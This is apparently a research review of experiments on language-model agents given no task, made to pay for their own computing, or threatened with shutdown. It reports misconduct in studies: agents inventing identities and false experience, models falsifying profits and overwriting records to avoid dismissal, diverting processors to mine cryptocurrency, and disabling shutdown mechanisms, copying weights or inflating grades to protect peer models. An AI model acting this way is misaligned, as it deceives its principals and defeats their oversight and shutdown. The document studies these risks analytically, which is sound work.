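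Of the three explanations, the effect of the other agents in the town is the least certain, because each character in the mixed town ran on only one model. Four mixed towns would let every character run on each of the four models once, and repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance. To test the effect of the prompt, the researchers could keep the same needs but remove the rule that punching raises influence and the hint about revenge. If Gemini agents still burned buildings, the evidence that the model itself is responsible would be much stronger.

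## Language-model agents with neither task nor need

The agents in Emergence World had no assigned task, but their energy fell constantly and they died if they ignored it. Other experiments have removed the need as well, so nothing runs low and no agent can die. Such an agent's behavior has to come from the model, the wording of the prompt, or the objects and notes around it.

### Ten cycles and an operator who only answers

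In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, and the program immediately restarted it with that note and its earlier messages. The agent could store named notes in a lasting memory and message a human operator, who answered but never started a conversation. Its prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

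Szeider found three patterns. Agents carried out projects in 7 runs, experimented on their own thinking in 4, and reflected on their own nature in 7.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on own thinking | Reflection on own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

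The result with OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and o3, is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven projects had been distributed at random among the 18 runs, all six OpenAI runs would have had one only about once in 2,650 tries. The Opus result is less certain, because a model that reflects in only half of its runs would still have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three. Szeider calls such consistency deterministic, which seems too strong for three runs.

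In one o3 run, the agent first set itself the goal of building a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as the subject. Ants mark good routes with a scent, or pheromone, that attracts other ants, and some route-finding algorithms copy this. In cycles 3 to 5, the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes and outlined the algorithm. It then analysed a version with only two routes to find when the algorithm would settle down and when it would oscillate. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned a test and wrote a Python program for it, but it could not run code. In cycle 10, it checked the program by reasoning through it step by step, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

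This behaviour meets the definition of a goal reasonably well. The agent worked towards the same outcome for most of the run, and when it couldn't run its program, it found another way to check it. The agent had no need that a better algorithm would satisfy.

Some other agents took their direction from the operator. In the Gemini run that turned to experiments, the agent asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent can look into anything it likes. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In one Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent later concluded that finitude creates meaning. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, which never chose projects, averaged 5 to 8 messages per run, compared with 0.7 for o3. Talking to the operator may have encouraged introspection, or introspective models may have had more to ask.

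### Thirteen agents on an island

A year later, in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a body and far more time. Their agent, Eko, was the coding assistant Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7. It controlled a figure on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects.

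Thirteen Eko agents each spent 30 hours alone on a separate copy of the island. Every hour, the program restored the island to its starting state and began a new session. Only the agent's own files carried over, including a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

The agents invented challenges for themselves. One tried to put a cube on all eleven platforms in a single session. Another laid out a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats. Others bowled with the rock or used the ring as a basketball hoop.

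Agent 1 decided in its first hour to climb the Spire, the tallest column on the island, but its jump fell 3.3 metres short. It tried standing on a block, throwing blocks up from a nearby platform and stacking two blocks. It twice left to do something else, then reached the top in the fifth hour by using the rock as an extra step. Persisting through several failed methods is good evidence of a goal. Eight of the 13 agents eventually made the climb.

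Cloos and colleagues took four signs of play from theorists of human and animal play:

- The agent follows unnecessary rules or pursues challenges of its own invention.
- It returns to a finished activity and varies it.
- It treats objects or events as something they are not.
- It holds its goals lightly, changing or dropping them as the activity develops.

A language model searched the logs for episodes that showed at least one of these signs in the agent's physical actions. It found 682 episodes in 23 runs. The Claude agents averaged 38 episodes per run, compared with 22 for five agents running on Kimi K2.6 and 15 for five running on GPT-5.5. A new self-chosen goal was enough to count as an episode, so the totals partly measure how often an agent started something. In a separate comparison of the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on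 each sign. That score added up all of an agent's episodes, so it also depended partly on how active the agent was.

One episode is relevant to the worry that an agent might raise a number without achieving what it is meant to measure. Agent 10 wrote a program for juggling two blocks, which reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent noticed the discrepancy, worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks before they left its reach, and cancelled its record. It then completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. An agent trained to maximise the count would have had a reason to keep the false result.

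The activities also left the agents more capable. Cloos and colleagues compared them with 13 new agents that used the same model but had blank memory files, giving both groups an hour for each of four tasks. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, against 3.5 for the new agents. The experienced agents were no better at building a single tall tower, but eight of them built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new agents. The island starts with enough cubes for only two such towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one experienced agent's files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two.

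Bostrom listed better cognition and better technology among the aims that help with almost any goal. The Eko agents didn't know that tests would follow when they gained this kind of knowledge, so its later usefulness doesn't show that they sought it as an instrumental goal.

### Little to gain and little to lose

Neither experiment gives clear evidence of hoarding, but the agents had little reason to hoard. Agent 9 discovered it could make unlimited blocks with the rock, yet from the fifteenth hour on it mostly made patterns with the original twelve cubes. Agent 1 left 25 blocks scattered across a plain. A stockpile would have been pointless, since the program cleared the island every hour.

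The agents accumulated only text. The Eko agents' files grew steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything, but they had been told that memory was "precious" and that they must not delete entries from the event log. In Szeider's experiment, Opus finished with an average of 32 stored notes and Grok with 6. Storing a note carried no penalty, and no amount counts as more than enough for an agent without needs. The definition of hoarding therefore hardly applies to such agents.

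The island was also a poor test of self-preservation, because an agent that fell into the sea reappeared unharmed at its starting point. Agent 9 used this to "wear" the ring. It placed the ring at the starting point and stepped off the edge so that it would reappear inside it. The agents also knew about the hourly resets. Agent 1 expected its scattered blocks to vanish, so it took a last walk among them.

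The Eko agents often ended their turns as though they had finished, and a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without hourly resets, they tended to become less active after a few hours and fall into idle loops. This is only weak evidence against a strong urge to keep running, because they had been told in their prompt that a message would restart them, so ending a turn carried no risk.

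According to Szeider, no agent asked for greater capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to persist beyond its session. The lack of attempts to persist shows little, because the agents could only write notes and send messages, and their prompt didn't mention an end. The lack of requests is more informative, because the agents sent the operator about 79 messages in total and could have asked for more tools in any of them. Still, if agents made such a request in one run out of ten on average, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none in 18 runs.

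Agents did control their environment on the island. When they set down the rock or stacked blocks to reach the Spire, they changed their surroundings and then benefited from the change, which lasted until the next reset. Agent 1 also placed a block on the Spire as a monument, later knocked it off, and climbed back up to restore it. This shows an agent maintaining an outcome it had chosen, but it isn't self-repair, because the agent's own functioning was never damaged.

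In early runs, before Cloos and colleagues confined the agents to a sandbox, some agents read the source code of their world. Others found experiments running in parallel and began to interact with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment. The paper doesn't report how often any of this happened, and ordinary exploration could explain it. Even so, the later agents behaved well partly because the sandbox limited what they could reach. An agent can interfere with someone else's work while exploring, even if it doesn't want to control anything.

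### How much the prompt supplied

Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" By the definitions used here, that comes close to an instruction to explore. The o3 agent that studied ants copied the phrase "continuous exploration" into its own objective. But the prompt didn't mention ants. Every model also received the same text, so the prompt can't explain why some models built things while others reflected.

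The island experiment had a similar problem. Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, quotes Cloos as wanting as few constraints as possible, to see what agents do without instructions. Yet a file in the main runs described Eko as "naturally curious" and easily bored. That description is a drive, so the agents in those runs were not entirely without needs.

Cloos and colleagues tested this file's influence by running five more agents without it and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which is good evidence that the described personality was unnecessary. But other cues remained in the memory template and the island itself. The template included instructions to label unproven beliefs as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged the experiments that the paper presents as signs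 of a scientific attitude. The island's designers had named a column the Spire and, according to Wright, deliberately left its top just out of reach. Repeating the experiment with numbered objects instead of evocatively named ones would show how much the names mattered.

With fewer cues, most agents do very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models folders of invented public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables, and prompts like "Do what you want." Each run lasted up to 50 turns. In 80.3% of 1,800 such runs, the agent wrote no file and continued to the turn limit, mostly reading and rereading. The agent produced a file or a self-chosen task in 18.7% of runs, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a summary. In nearly a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

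Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. It found something to pursue in all three of Szeider's runs, but in this study it produced a file or chose a task in only 32% of its runs among the records and 11% of those in a nearly empty folder. The prompt may not account for the whole gap, because the studies also differed in their tools and in how the program kept the agent going. Together, these parts of the set-up seem to determine whether a model does much at all, while the choice of model has more influence on what it does.

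Wording had little effect when it only pointed agents towards the material. Kozachek and Srivastava tried "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", and nine of the models behaved almost as before. In *TerraLingua*, by contrast, telling agents to be creative changed what happened to whole populations. A prompt may need to name an aim before it has much effect on weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in Kozachek and Srivastava's test, worked on an unresolved problem in the records in 87% of its runs, so idleness may be less common in newer models.

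An agent with nothing to work on may also test its limits more. Kozachek and Srivastava counted 0.87 turns of probing per run in the nearly empty folder, compared with 0.34 in the folder of records. In the runs with records, most of the probing was reasoning about blocked software, with few attempts to escape.

Steady activity doesn't prove that an agent has a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the task with "xxxx" partway through a run but kept the history and current surroundings. Agents could keep acting without the task because the context still suggested a next step. The Eko agent that drew a new figure every hour had similar cues in its files, which contained a mistaken note that jumping was useless for climbing and a growing list of finished figures. At the start of each session, those notes made another drawing the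 obvious next step.

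## Agents that must pay for their own computing

A language-model agent uses rented processor time and electricity whenever it runs. In the famine test and in Emergence World, the experimenters paid for both, and the energy that agents competed for was only a number in a program. A few developers have given agents a balance of money or credits, so that the need to pay for computing takes the place of hunger.

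### Automaton's rules and its known results

The best-known attempt is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software from February 2026. According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it as the first AI that "earns its existence". When someone starts a copy, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and gets access to Conway Cloud, a computing service built for AI agents. The person supplies a "genesis prompt", the agent's first instruction. The agent then repeatedly reads its situation and its balance, chooses an action and observes the result. It can run programs, register web addresses and make payments.

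The agent's balance determines how well it can think. With enough money, it uses one of the most capable models. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. Close to zero, it thinks as little as possible and looks for any source of income, and at zero it stops. A low balance therefore makes the agent less able to earn. Like the robot whose motors slow down at low charge, it has a reason to build up a reserve early.

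An agent with money to spare can rent another server, fund a wallet for a copy of itself, write the copy's first instruction and start the copy running. It can also rewrite its own code, except for a "constitution" of three ranked laws that every copy inherits. The first forbids harm, even if the agent must stop running as a result. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids deception and lets the creator inspect everything the agent does. These laws are instructions that the agent can't change, but a person could start a version with different laws because the software is open source.

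The software permits all of this, but there is little evidence of what running copies have earned. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch, but registration doesn't show that an agent has any income. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article posted by Tiphis, is presented as the work of an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for over 230 hours. It reports a balance of $7.61 and 371 child agents, all dead. It also lists ways of earning that "actually work", but gives no income figure for any of them and ends with a request for tips. The $7.61 could be left over from a deposit, since the software lets the creator add funds.

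### Looking for work by email

More evidence about earnings comes from iLands, a separate platform where agents pay for their activity in credits called tokens. The founder valued 1,000 tokens at roughly one dollar in a statement that Smith (2026) reposted in September. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of about 230 tokens (23 cents) a day. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", and new funds can wake it.

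Only 173 agents were in Deep Rest at the time, but the others weren't necessarily earning enough to pay for their computing. The starting balance alone lasts 13 to 43 days at the average rate of spending, and the company was still covering much of the cost.

Many of the agents looked for customers by email. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) describes half a dozen offers of research help in two days. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose service had received no orders in 26 days and which called looking for work "a survival mechanic". *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes buying an article from an agent called Sarah Kelly, which said the payment was its first from outside the platform. At the average rate of spending, $8 would cover an agent's costs for about five weeks. iLands' own site, *The User-Generated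 Agent Network*, features bigger successes, such as a $100 licence for two songs, but the company chose these examples from more than 77,000 active agents.

The agents may have sent the emails because they had adopted a goal of earning money, or because the platform shows them a falling balance, tells them that work will refill it and gives them an email account. Nobody has published a comparison with iLands agents whose balance never falls.

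### Two agents told to earn or die

In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra tested two agents in a simulated internet. Chopra began by telling them to make money "by any means necessary" and pay it into a Bitcoin wallet. Each $100 would buy a million more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and Chopra warned that an agent that ran out would "DIE". Chopra told one agent that it had 10,000 tokens left, worth $1 at that rate, and the other that it had 1 million, worth $100.

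Both agents could run commands, search the web, fetch pages, send email and use the wallet. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, invented the response to everything the agents did, so their actions reached no real person. Chopra doesn't say in the account which model ran the agents.

Neither agent earned anything. The one with 10,000 tokens kept checking its budget, grouped its commands to save tokens and abandoned plans that would use too many. It often reminded itself to stay within the law, and at the end it wrote that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems".

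The agent with 1 million tokens explored more widely. It submitted five answers to small online jobs for a possible $10, but none had been approved when it reached the 50-turn limit. When a job site asked for its real identity, it invented a name, date of birth, address and phone number. It also claimed work experience it could not support when it applied for a $120 job.

The agent with a hundred times more tokens was less honest, whereas a simple survival motive should make the agent with fewer tokens lie more. With one run each, this could easily be chance, and a longer run also gives an agent more occasions to lie. Both agents suspected early on that their world was simulated, and when Chopra added a statement that it was real, the agent became more suspicious. The invented identity is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would treat a real site, although the other agent had the same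 suspicion and still refused to cheat.

The prompt also included an instruction to earn money, so an agent that looked for work may have been following that instruction. Testing one version of the prompt without the instruction, and another without the sentence about dying, would show which of them led agents to look for work.

### A thousand threats of shutdown

*Survive at All Costs* tested far more cases with a benchmark called SurvivalBench. It combines 20 fields, such as healthcare and finance, with 10 roles for the AI and 5 crises, such as bankruptcy or a better competitor, to make 1,000 scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two options for each scenario, and people checked them. The safe option is legal and ethical but may lead to the agent's shutdown. The risky one protects the agent by harming other people, for instance by secretly altering a competitor's test results.

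Each model had to write a "superficial thought" for users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see, and choose an option in each. The risky rate is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which a model chose the harmful option. The table shows the rates for seven of the 20 models, averaged over three rounds.

| Model | Risky choice shown to users | Risky choice in "inner thought" | Refused to choose |
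|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

*Survive at All Costs* suggests that the safest models may have low rates of risky choices mainly because they refuse to answer. This is true of GPT-oss-120B, which answered only about 0.4% of the scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.1 answered about two thirds of them and made a risky inner choice in 4% of those.

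The difference between the secret and public thoughts may come from the test's instructions, though it looks like concealment. The researchers asked for both thoughts, and a model could treat that as a request to write a character with a hidden agenda. A later experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. When the researchers asked for only one choice, Llama-3.1-8B took the risky option in 4.1% of cases instead of 45.9%, and Qwen3-8B in 8.2% instead of 25.8%. That experiment covered only three small models, so it is unclear how far GPT-5-Chat's 92.7% would fall.

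The paper's case study tested what models did instead of what they said they would choose. Four models acted as a company's financial manager. They were told that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal, and they knew their work might go unchecked. In five runs each, all four correctly reported two profitable years. By the third loss-making year, three of the models reported a false profit in four of their five runs, and the fourth did so in two. In some runs, models also overwrote the original records.

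The agents changed real files in their simulated company, which is better evidence than private reasoning. However, a manager has nothing to hide in profitable years. A version with losses but no threat of dismissal would show whether the models were protecting themselves or only avoiding bad news.

To reduce risky choices, the researchers looked for a *persona vector*, a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a trait, in this case self-preservation. Subtracting the vector while the model wrote its answer made risky choices rarer, and adding it made them more common. Large adjustments either way could damage the model's general performance. The result shows that developers can adjust the behaviour, but not that they have removed a wish to survive, because the vector could represent playing a character who wants to survive.

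Wording also changed the rate. Adding a passage that called the mission the most important thing and warned that shutdown would end it raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 8.2% to 46.4%. A passage about the model's value to society raised it only to 14.6%, and one about long-term benefits to 17.5%. We would expect this pattern if survival were a means to completing the task, but the mission passage also told the model that it would become "useless", which could have affected the rate separately.

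### Paying its own way

A person who pays for an agent's computing can normally end it by no longer paying. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that this control disappears once an agent can buy its own computing. They describe four levels:

1. A person pays for the agent and can stop it easily.
2. The agent covers its own costs but depends on one host, which can still shut it down.
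3. The agent starts copies on other hosts, so closing one server no longer ends the whole line.
4. The agent also changes its methods and code when a site bans it or a source of income dries up.

The second level requires an agent's expected income to cover the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. The third requires copies to appear faster than others can remove them. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts a new one every 30 days, but hosts find and shut down each copy after 20 days. The population then halves about every six weeks, however much money the agents have.

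Income is a serious obstacle. Qu and colleagues give about a dollar an hour as a low running cost for a capable agent, so Sarah Kelly's $8 would last a working day. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Lack of skill will probably become less of an obstacle as models improve, but competition may become more of one. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* expects agents to bid down the price of online work until it barely covers their computing, and some to turn to crime because it can pay better. Qu and colleagues see the same danger of crime in any agent that optimises for steady revenue. High costs would therefore limit the number of agents without ensuring that the remaining ones are honest.

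An agent also has no legal identity, so it can't easily open a bank account. It can use cryptocurrency instead, because whoever holds the key controls the money. But customers and job sites may still ask who they are dealing with. Chopra's honest agent would not break verification systems, while the other agent invented a person, so weak identity checks could mainly exclude honest agents.

Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal status under which courts could fine an agent or freeze its funds, but they warn that the people behind the agent could use the status to escape liability. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to advanced AI would be disastrous. Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers for agents, so that businesses could refuse known offenders while lawful agents continued working.

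Providers have the most direct power over these agents. Automatons can use Claude, GPT and Gemini models, whose makers could withdraw access. An agent running on a model with downloadable weights could move elsewhere, but it would still need someone to rent it a machine. Qu and colleagues reply that such control affects how common these agents are, not whether they can exist. This seems right, though the harm they can do depends greatly on how common they are. Qu and colleagues establish that an agent can be independent of any one user, but it still depends on customers, hosts and a payment network.

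Cutting off an agent's money may not stop it permanently either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that anyone can send funds to a bankrupt agent on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) and restart it.

Financial independence also doesn't determine an agent's goal. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's main objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent doesn't rewrite it. In this report's terms, their agent is still following an instruction after the developer has gone.

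### Survivors that never tried to survive

As in Tierra, a population can keep itself going even if none of its members has a goal of surviving. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a network of servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server applies fixed rules in this order:

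1. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends all its Bitcoin to the richest server it knows and lets its lease run out.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more.
3. If it can pay for a new server and still keep a reserve, it starts one and gives it 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

The reserve is 60 × (1 + c) days of rent, where c is a "caution" value that each new server inherits with a small random change. The first server had a caution of 0.5, so it kept 90 days of rent in reserve.

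Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual server code against a simulated payment network and rental market. With €10,000 and no income, the population grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it lasted all 510 days of the test, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Servers with low caution reproduced faster and became more common, while high caution brought no visible advantage when income paused. Selection therefore favoured smaller reserves over hoarding, although a longer pause might have changed that.

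An individual server gives away its last money rather than preserving itself. The network also remains easy to control. Every server checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any update, so whoever controls the repository could stop them all.

An observer of language-model agents could mistake selection for learning. Suppose 1,000 agents start with equal funds, and 20 of them happen to send begging emails that bring in enough to pay for their computing. Once the others have run out of money, every remaining agent begs. Someone who first saw the agents at that point might conclude that they had learned to beg because they were short of money, although no agent had changed its behaviour.

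To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to follow individual agents and vary their funds. An agent that starts begging when its balance falls and stops when someone refills it is responding to a need. If it begs equally often whatever its balance, it may simply have a habit that earns money. Training a model to be indifferent to its own shutdown would address only the first case, because even among indifferent agents, those that earn enough to pay their bills would be the ones that remain.

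## The same behaviour in agents that were given a task

Agents with bodily needs built shelters in Crafter, and an agent rewarded for empowerment dammed a lava flow. To tell whether the drives caused this behaviour, we need to know whether agents given an ordinary task do the same. Instrumental convergence predicts that they will, because shelter and spare resources can help with a task as much as with a need.

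### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three members, and the arena contained walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

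After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so touching a box earned nothing directly. The table shows what the teams learned and roughly how many games they had played by then.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played |
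|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide behind them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | After stage 5 |

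In a separate measurement, reaching the fourth stage took 132 million games and 34 hours of training. Baker and colleagues had expected that stage to be the last, but the simulation let agents move a box while standing on it and gripping it. Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it across the arena.

The forts meet the test for environment control, since the locks held and the hiders then benefited from them. The layout also changed from game to game, so the hiders were working towards the same outcome in different circumstances. They were much slower to change strategy. They took about 10 million games to learn to remove the ramps, so they developed this defence through further training rather than by working it out during a game.

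In the sixth stage, the hiders locked boxes they had no use for, which comes close to hoarding. They did this because a seeker could use the boxes, whereas a homeostatic agent stores food because it may run short itself. A set point wouldn't limit how many boxes a hider locks, since a box's value depends on what the rival needs. The limit in the game was time, and small teams often failed to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

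Hiding could also count as a drive. Baker and colleagues presented it as the goal of a game, but the learning program received only a number that was lower when a seeker could see a hider. A designer who wanted a timid robot could write the same reward and call it a fear of being seen, and training would produce the same forts. For agents that learn from reward, what the reward depends on matters more than whether its designer considers it a task.

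### Curious agents in the same arena

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this world with a reward for novelty instead of hiding. The program counted how often each state had occurred and rewarded the agent for reaching rare ones. When a state consisted only of a box's position on the floor, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the researchers added the box's rotation and velocity, or used everything that one to three agents could observe, the boxes moved far less.

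A likely reason is that small changes became enough to earn the reward. If each measurement falls into one of ten ranges, a box's position has 100 possible states. Adding its angle and its speed in two directions raises the number to 100,000, so an agent can keep finding new states by nudging a box on the spot. A second curiosity method, which rewards observations unfamiliar to a neural network, did only slightly better with full observations.

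Baker and colleagues conclude that curiosity, unlike competition, requires a designer to pick out the interesting parts of the world by hand. Their comparison supports this for their arena, but the hiders had a different reward from the curious agents and also faced opponents who kept improving. Testing two curious teams that could interfere with each other would show how much of the fort-building came from rivalry alone.

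The researchers then gave both kinds of agent five new tasks. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and scored higher than curious or untrained ones on three of them, including placing boxes on marked spots. On a fourth, building a shelter around a cylinder, untrained agents learned slightly faster and did equally well in the end, so the hiders had not acquired a general tendency to build shelters. Baker and colleagues think the network stored its skills in a form that is hard to reuse.

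### Computing capacity that no task required

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a language model called ROME, describes an agent that diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. The agent did this without being prompted, and its tasks did not require it.

The ROME team call this an "instrumental side effect" of training agents to use tools, but they don't say what goal the mining served. They describe no use of the proceeds, and cryptocurrency wouldn't have helped an agent pass tests on its code. The model could have reproduced something from the code it had read. ROME trained on more than a million recorded runs, so an act that occurred in one run in 100,000 would appear about ten times, even if no reward encouraged it.

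To show that the agent wanted resources, the team would need evidence that mining became more common as training went on, or that agents spent what they gained. They give no rates, but they report that the security violations, which included the mining, came and went without a clear pattern over time. This is weak evidence that training was not strengthening a mining habit.

The incident still matters for interpreting drives because it shows that an agent can take resources without needing them. If an Automaton running out of money had done the same, most observers would have blamed its low balance. The team learned of the problem from firewall alerts and at first treated it as an ordinary security incident. An operator who looked only at the agent's task performance would have missed it.

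### Protecting another model

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), language models acted against their task, whereas locking a ramp helped the hiders with theirs. The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two Claude models (Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), two Gemini 3 models (Pro and Flash), and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

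Each model worked for a fictional company, OpenBrain. In some scenarios its job was to grade another agent, whose results were always bad enough to fail, and company policy was to shut down any agent that failed. In other scenarios its job was to clear a server that held the other agent's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly meant the other agent would be shut down or deleted, and nobody told the model to prevent that.

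The model also had a memory file about earlier dealings with this "peer". The file described 47 rounds of trust games, according to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team that prints the prompts in full. The peer's trust score in the file was 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, so the researchers could compare a good partner with a bad one in the same situation.

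All eight models protected the peer in some way. They raised its grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved differently when they believed nobody was watching. To separate protection from ordinary generosity in marking, the researchers subtracted the share of grades a model inflated when low grades did not lead to shutdown. A model that inflated 45% of grades under the shutdown policy and 15% without it would score 30 percentage points.

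Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Models also protected untrustworthy peers, but less often.

Models may have done some of the copying out of caution about deleting an expensive file, but that doesn't explain why they did more for a peer they had reason to trust. The peer's usefulness is not a good explanation either, since the peer could do nothing for the model during the task.

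Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had a peer and in 1% when it did not. A stable drive to keep running would have been present in both cases, so something about having a peer must have prompted most of these acts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that if it were shut down, its peer would "lose its partner".

### Colleagues of either kind

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust level. In most scenarios, protection again increased with trust. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, their results had also changed, so the 99.7% seems to describe the model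 as it was served at the time rather than a fixed trait.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates for humans and AI agents did not differ significantly. Solidarity among AI systems is therefore an unlikely explanation, and reluctance to harm a colleague is a more likely one. This reluctance might come from safety training that models apply too broadly, or from the many stories about loyal colleagues in their training text.

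The models usually recognised that they were breaking instructions. In 99% of its runs with misconduct, Kimi K2.5 acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and offered a justification. The justification may not be the real reason for the misconduct, but the acknowledgement shows that the model recognised the conflict.

The replicators followed only one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later stages of training, and training didn't remove the tendency. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct went from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1. Over the same stages, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving differently when unwatched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copying would have concluded that training had solved most of the problem.

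### Prompts that press a goal

Kahn also describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier reports of models using blackmail or sabotage to avoid shutdown. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. When they removed that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. They said companies almost never write such prompts.

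Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such emphasis. Every scenario in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* did, however, end with a general instruction not to stop before completing the task and to "continue working until you have no further actions to take".

This weakens Song's point less than it seems to. In the DeepMind finding, a model avoids shutdown because it has a goal to finish. In Song's experiments, finishing the task meant letting the peer be shut down, so pressure to finish should have reduced peer-preservation. But the agents were also told in the same passage that they did not need permission to complete a task, which could have had the opposite effect by encouraging them to rely on their own judgement. The follow-up includes a version without the passage to check its influence.

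Other experiments support the DeepMind finding for behaviour that does serve a goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often agents schemed, meaning they covertly worked against the people in charge, when they had a long-term goal, were under pressure, had both or had neither. A goal alone raised the rate to 74–81% in four older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and adding pressure raised it little further. Some scheming also occurred with neither. In *Survive at All Costs*, stressing the mission had a similar effect.

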